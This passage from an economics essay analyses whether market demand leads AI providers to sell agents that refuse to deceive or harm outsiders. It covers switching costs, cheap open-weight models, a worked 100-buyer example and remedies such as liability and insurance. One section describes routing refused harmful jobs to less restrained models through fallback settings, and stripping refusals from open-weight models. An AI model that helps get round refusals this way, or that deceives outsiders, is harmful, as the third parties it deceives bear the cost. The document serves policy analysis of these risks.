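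### Adding more providers

Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it cannot show that customer demand would produce restraint in a less concentrated market. Another appendix sketches a market with several providers. Each customer can bargain for a lower fee by threatening to switch, but safety training is worth as much to it as before. Tsoy therefore concludes that investment in safety training does not change, and that the results should not depend much on the number of providers.

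If that is right, demanding customers can produce restraint even in a market with many providers, at least for harm the customers pay for. But Tsoy's conclusion requires switching providers to be somewhat difficult. If customers could switch freely, providers would undercut each other until none made a profit, and they would leave the market.

The sketch also doesn't cover the case where several providers split the customers. In the main model, a provider with more customers trains more, because one round of training helps them all. If four providers each had a quarter of the customers, the same formula with *ρ* at 0.5 implies that each would train on about a sixteenth as many examples as a single provider serving all of them would. Companies that can train models themselves could make up the difference, but each would have to pay for it separately.

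Open-weight models raise a similar problem. Tsoy argues that their availability only lowers fees. But a company that uses one generally ends up with less total safety training, because it no longer benefits from the provider's training.

Tsoy treats the companies as identical, so they all want the same amount of safety. In a real market, some want less, and the more providers there are, the more likely it is that one will serve those buyers.

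### How easily do buyers switch?

Many large companies already deal with several providers. In the a16z survey, 81% of respondents were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. But Wang and colleagues also report that switching costs are rising.

Usage records suggest companies are more attached to one model than this implies. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, examined how firms used AI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. By mid-2025, almost half of the firms used more than one model in a given month, up from about a quarter two years earlier. Most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their work to a single model, which suggests they were only experimenting with the others. But Azure did not yet offer Claude, so a firm that also used Claude elsewhere would appear more reliant on one model than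 it was.

Fradkin studied what developers on OpenRouter did when new models came out in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, while use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models barely changed. Developers seem mostly to have moved from one Claude model to the next. They also kept using the newer Claude more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini cost less than half as much ($1.25 per million tokens against $3) and scored higher on a coding test (72.9% against 60.4%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that tests don't measure, a strong brand, or better integration with coding tools. Trust in its behaviour could be one of those qualities, but the data cannot separate it from the others.

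Developers quickly adopted a cheap model from xAI despite the company's bad reputation. In late August 2025, less than two months after Grok's posts praising Hitler, xAI released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. Within a week it had a huge share of OpenRouter's traffic, according to Demirer and colleagues, helped by subsidised prices and partnerships with coding apps, one of which offered it free. Use of the leading rivals did not fall, so developers seem to have added Grok to the models they already used. The scandal evidently mattered less to these buyers than the price, though a large bank might have been more cautious.

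### Does easy switching reward restraint?

When customers can easily switch providers, providers benefit from offering restrained agents if customers find out that an agent has misbehaved and care about it. Those customers can leave quickly, and a new provider with a more honest agent can win them over without waiting years for contracts to end.

Competition among providers discourages restraint if customers mainly notice refusals. When one agent refuses a job, a company with several can give the job to another and keep the first for ordinary work. Suppose each of three agents refuses a harmful job 90% of the time, independently of the others. A company using one agent would get the job done 10% of the time, and a company that tried all three would get it done 27% of the time. Real models probably refuse many of the same jobs, which would lower the second figure, but if one of the three never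 refused, it would rise to 100%.

Software could make these switches without a manager deciding on each one. OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model to use under conditions they choose. If a developer made refusal one of those conditions, the least restrained model on the list would get the jobs the others refused.

The Azure data suggest that companies do not yet spread their work around like this. But a company could send 95% of its work to a restrained agent and the 5% where deception is profitable to a less restrained one. Market shares would then show strong demand for restraint, even though people outside the company benefited little from it.

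On balance, easy switching probably hurts restraint toward outsiders more than it helps, because companies notice refusals far more readily than harm to strangers.

### The pull of cheap models

Lower prices also draw companies away from the most restrained providers. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and other office work. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo averaged $1.41 per task in that test, and Amazon describes it as one of the cheapest models available.

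A careful buyer would also count the cost of failures. Ergo fails about 20 more tasks per 100 than Opus. If Opus cost $10 more per task, it would be the better buy only when a failure cost more than about $50 to fix. This calculation leaves out how either agent treats outsiders.

The economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts a similar split, in which users who gain little from AI take the cheap open model and those who gain a lot stay with premium ones. This could be bad for outsiders, because the work that moves to cheap models is often routine and plentiful, such as negotiating 10,000 small haulage jobs.

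Some large companies have already moved much of their AI work to open models. *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 that draws on a Financial Times report, says AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year. AT&T moves a task if an open model is cheaper and about as accurate. The dating app Tinder began sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models after its projected annual AI bill rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July.

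AT&T may be unusual. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, reported in August that open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in business, and that an AI engineer at the consultancy PwC had not seen companies use them at scale. Kulp adds that they are more popular in highly regulated industries. Although those industries face more legal risk than most, they may care less about a provider's reputation for safety than about keeping their data on their own machines, which protects them but not outsiders.

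Premium providers can still charge more. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet handled a minority of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025. They suggest that the benchmarks may miss differences in ability, or that users worry about open models' reputation, privacy and customer support. Most of these concerns are about protecting the buyer.

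Buyers respond more strongly to price when products are similar. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. That understates buyers' sensitivity to price, because better models tend to cost more and attract more users. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open model and estimated that a 10% price cut by one of them increased use of its version by about 11%. A provider can therefore charge for restraint while its model also does better work. If rivals catch up on quality, the provider will have to justify more of the extra price with restraint.

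That pressure may last, because Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money by running it for customers, according to Fried (2026) in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*. But providers with more restrained agents can cut prices too. Cheaper models from Anthropic and OpenAI have also helped businesses limit their bills, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, so a company may be able to save money without changing provider.

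### A market of 100 buyers

Suppose 100 companies bear different shares of the harm they cause. With the numbers from the opening section, leaving out brand loss, restraint costs each company $40,000 a year and cuts the harm the company is expected to cause from $80,000 to $20,000. Sixty of the companies bear 80% of the harm they cause, and the other 40 bear 30% or less.

| Companies | Share of harm borne | Yearly saving from restraint, each | Buy restraint? | Expected yearly harm, all together |
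|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | $48,000 | Yes | $1.2m |
| 40 | 30% or less | $18,000 or less | No | $3.2m |

If no company bought restraint, the expected harm would be $8m a year. With these choices it falls to $4.4m, and if all 100 companies bought restraint it would be $2m. Demand therefore prevents 60% of the harm that restraint could prevent, which is a large share for a market with no rules about restraint.

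But the 40 remaining companies cause 73% of the harm that is left. Restraint for them would cost $1.6m and avoid $2.4m of harm, which is a net gain overall, but the companies themselves would lose money on it.

Demand has created a restrained segment of the market, but no minimum standard for everyone. A haulier who needs work cannot easily deal only with companies in that segment. Many of the 40 companies bear little of the harm because their victims are unlikely to sue, so the outsiders left unprotected tend to be those with the fewest other remedies.

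The number of providers matters for these 40 companies. If only three providers sold capable agents, all three could refuse to sell an unrestrained one. With thirty, any provider that sold one while the others refused could win all 40 customers. But even a few providers may not all keep refusing, as OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon suggests.

### Reaching the other 40

Wider liability would help if it went far enough. Raising the 40 companies' share of the harm from 30% to 50% would increase each one's saving to only $30,000, and none would change its choice. At 70%, the saving would be $42,000 and all of them would buy restraint. In Tsoy's model the response is more gradual, because companies can add safety a little at a time. With *β* at 0.5, doubling the accident cost *b* would raise total training by up to 59%. Real buyers would probably respond in a way that falls between these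 two cases, since they choose among a limited number of agents but can also add filters and human review.

A legal minimum would reach the 40 directly. Tsoy finds that enforcing one on either the companies or the provider does not reduce safety investment, and raises it if the minimum is strict enough. This finding assumes perfect enforcement, which is hard to imagine for lies that no victim notices. Very strict rules could also make AI unprofitable for some companies or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies for safety training avoid that problem but cost public money.

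Compulsory insurance could give companies that are liable but too poor to pay a reason to choose restraint. Suppose courts would hold 15 of the 40 companies liable for 80% of the harm they cause, but these companies can afford to pay only 30%. If they had to buy full cover, and insurers priced each agent's risk accurately, restraint would lower each company's premium by $48,000 and all 15 would choose it. Expected harm in the whole market would fall from $4.4m to $3.5m. The other 25 companies, whose victims never sue, would pay low premiums and behave as before.

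A provider might also give every customer the restrained agent because one version costs less to maintain than two. Suppose a single provider serves all 100 companies. Each of the 40 would lose at least $22,000 a year if it had to take the restrained agent, which is the $40,000 cost minus a saving of at most $18,000. Together they would pay at least $880,000 a year for a separate unrestrained version, and up to $1.6m if they bore none of the harm. If that version cost $2m a year to train, test and support, the provider would sell only the restrained agent. As long as the 40 still found it worth using, expected harm would fall to $2m without any new law.

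Selling everyone the same restrained agent works only if no rival wants the business of companies that prefer unrestrained ones. A rival that sold only unrestrained agents would also have just one version to maintain, and it could start cheaply by removing the refusals from an open-weight model. Even without a rival, 400 such companies would pay at least $8.8m, enough to persuade a single provider to offer both versions. This approach needs no new law, but it works best with few providers and a small market for unrestrained agents.
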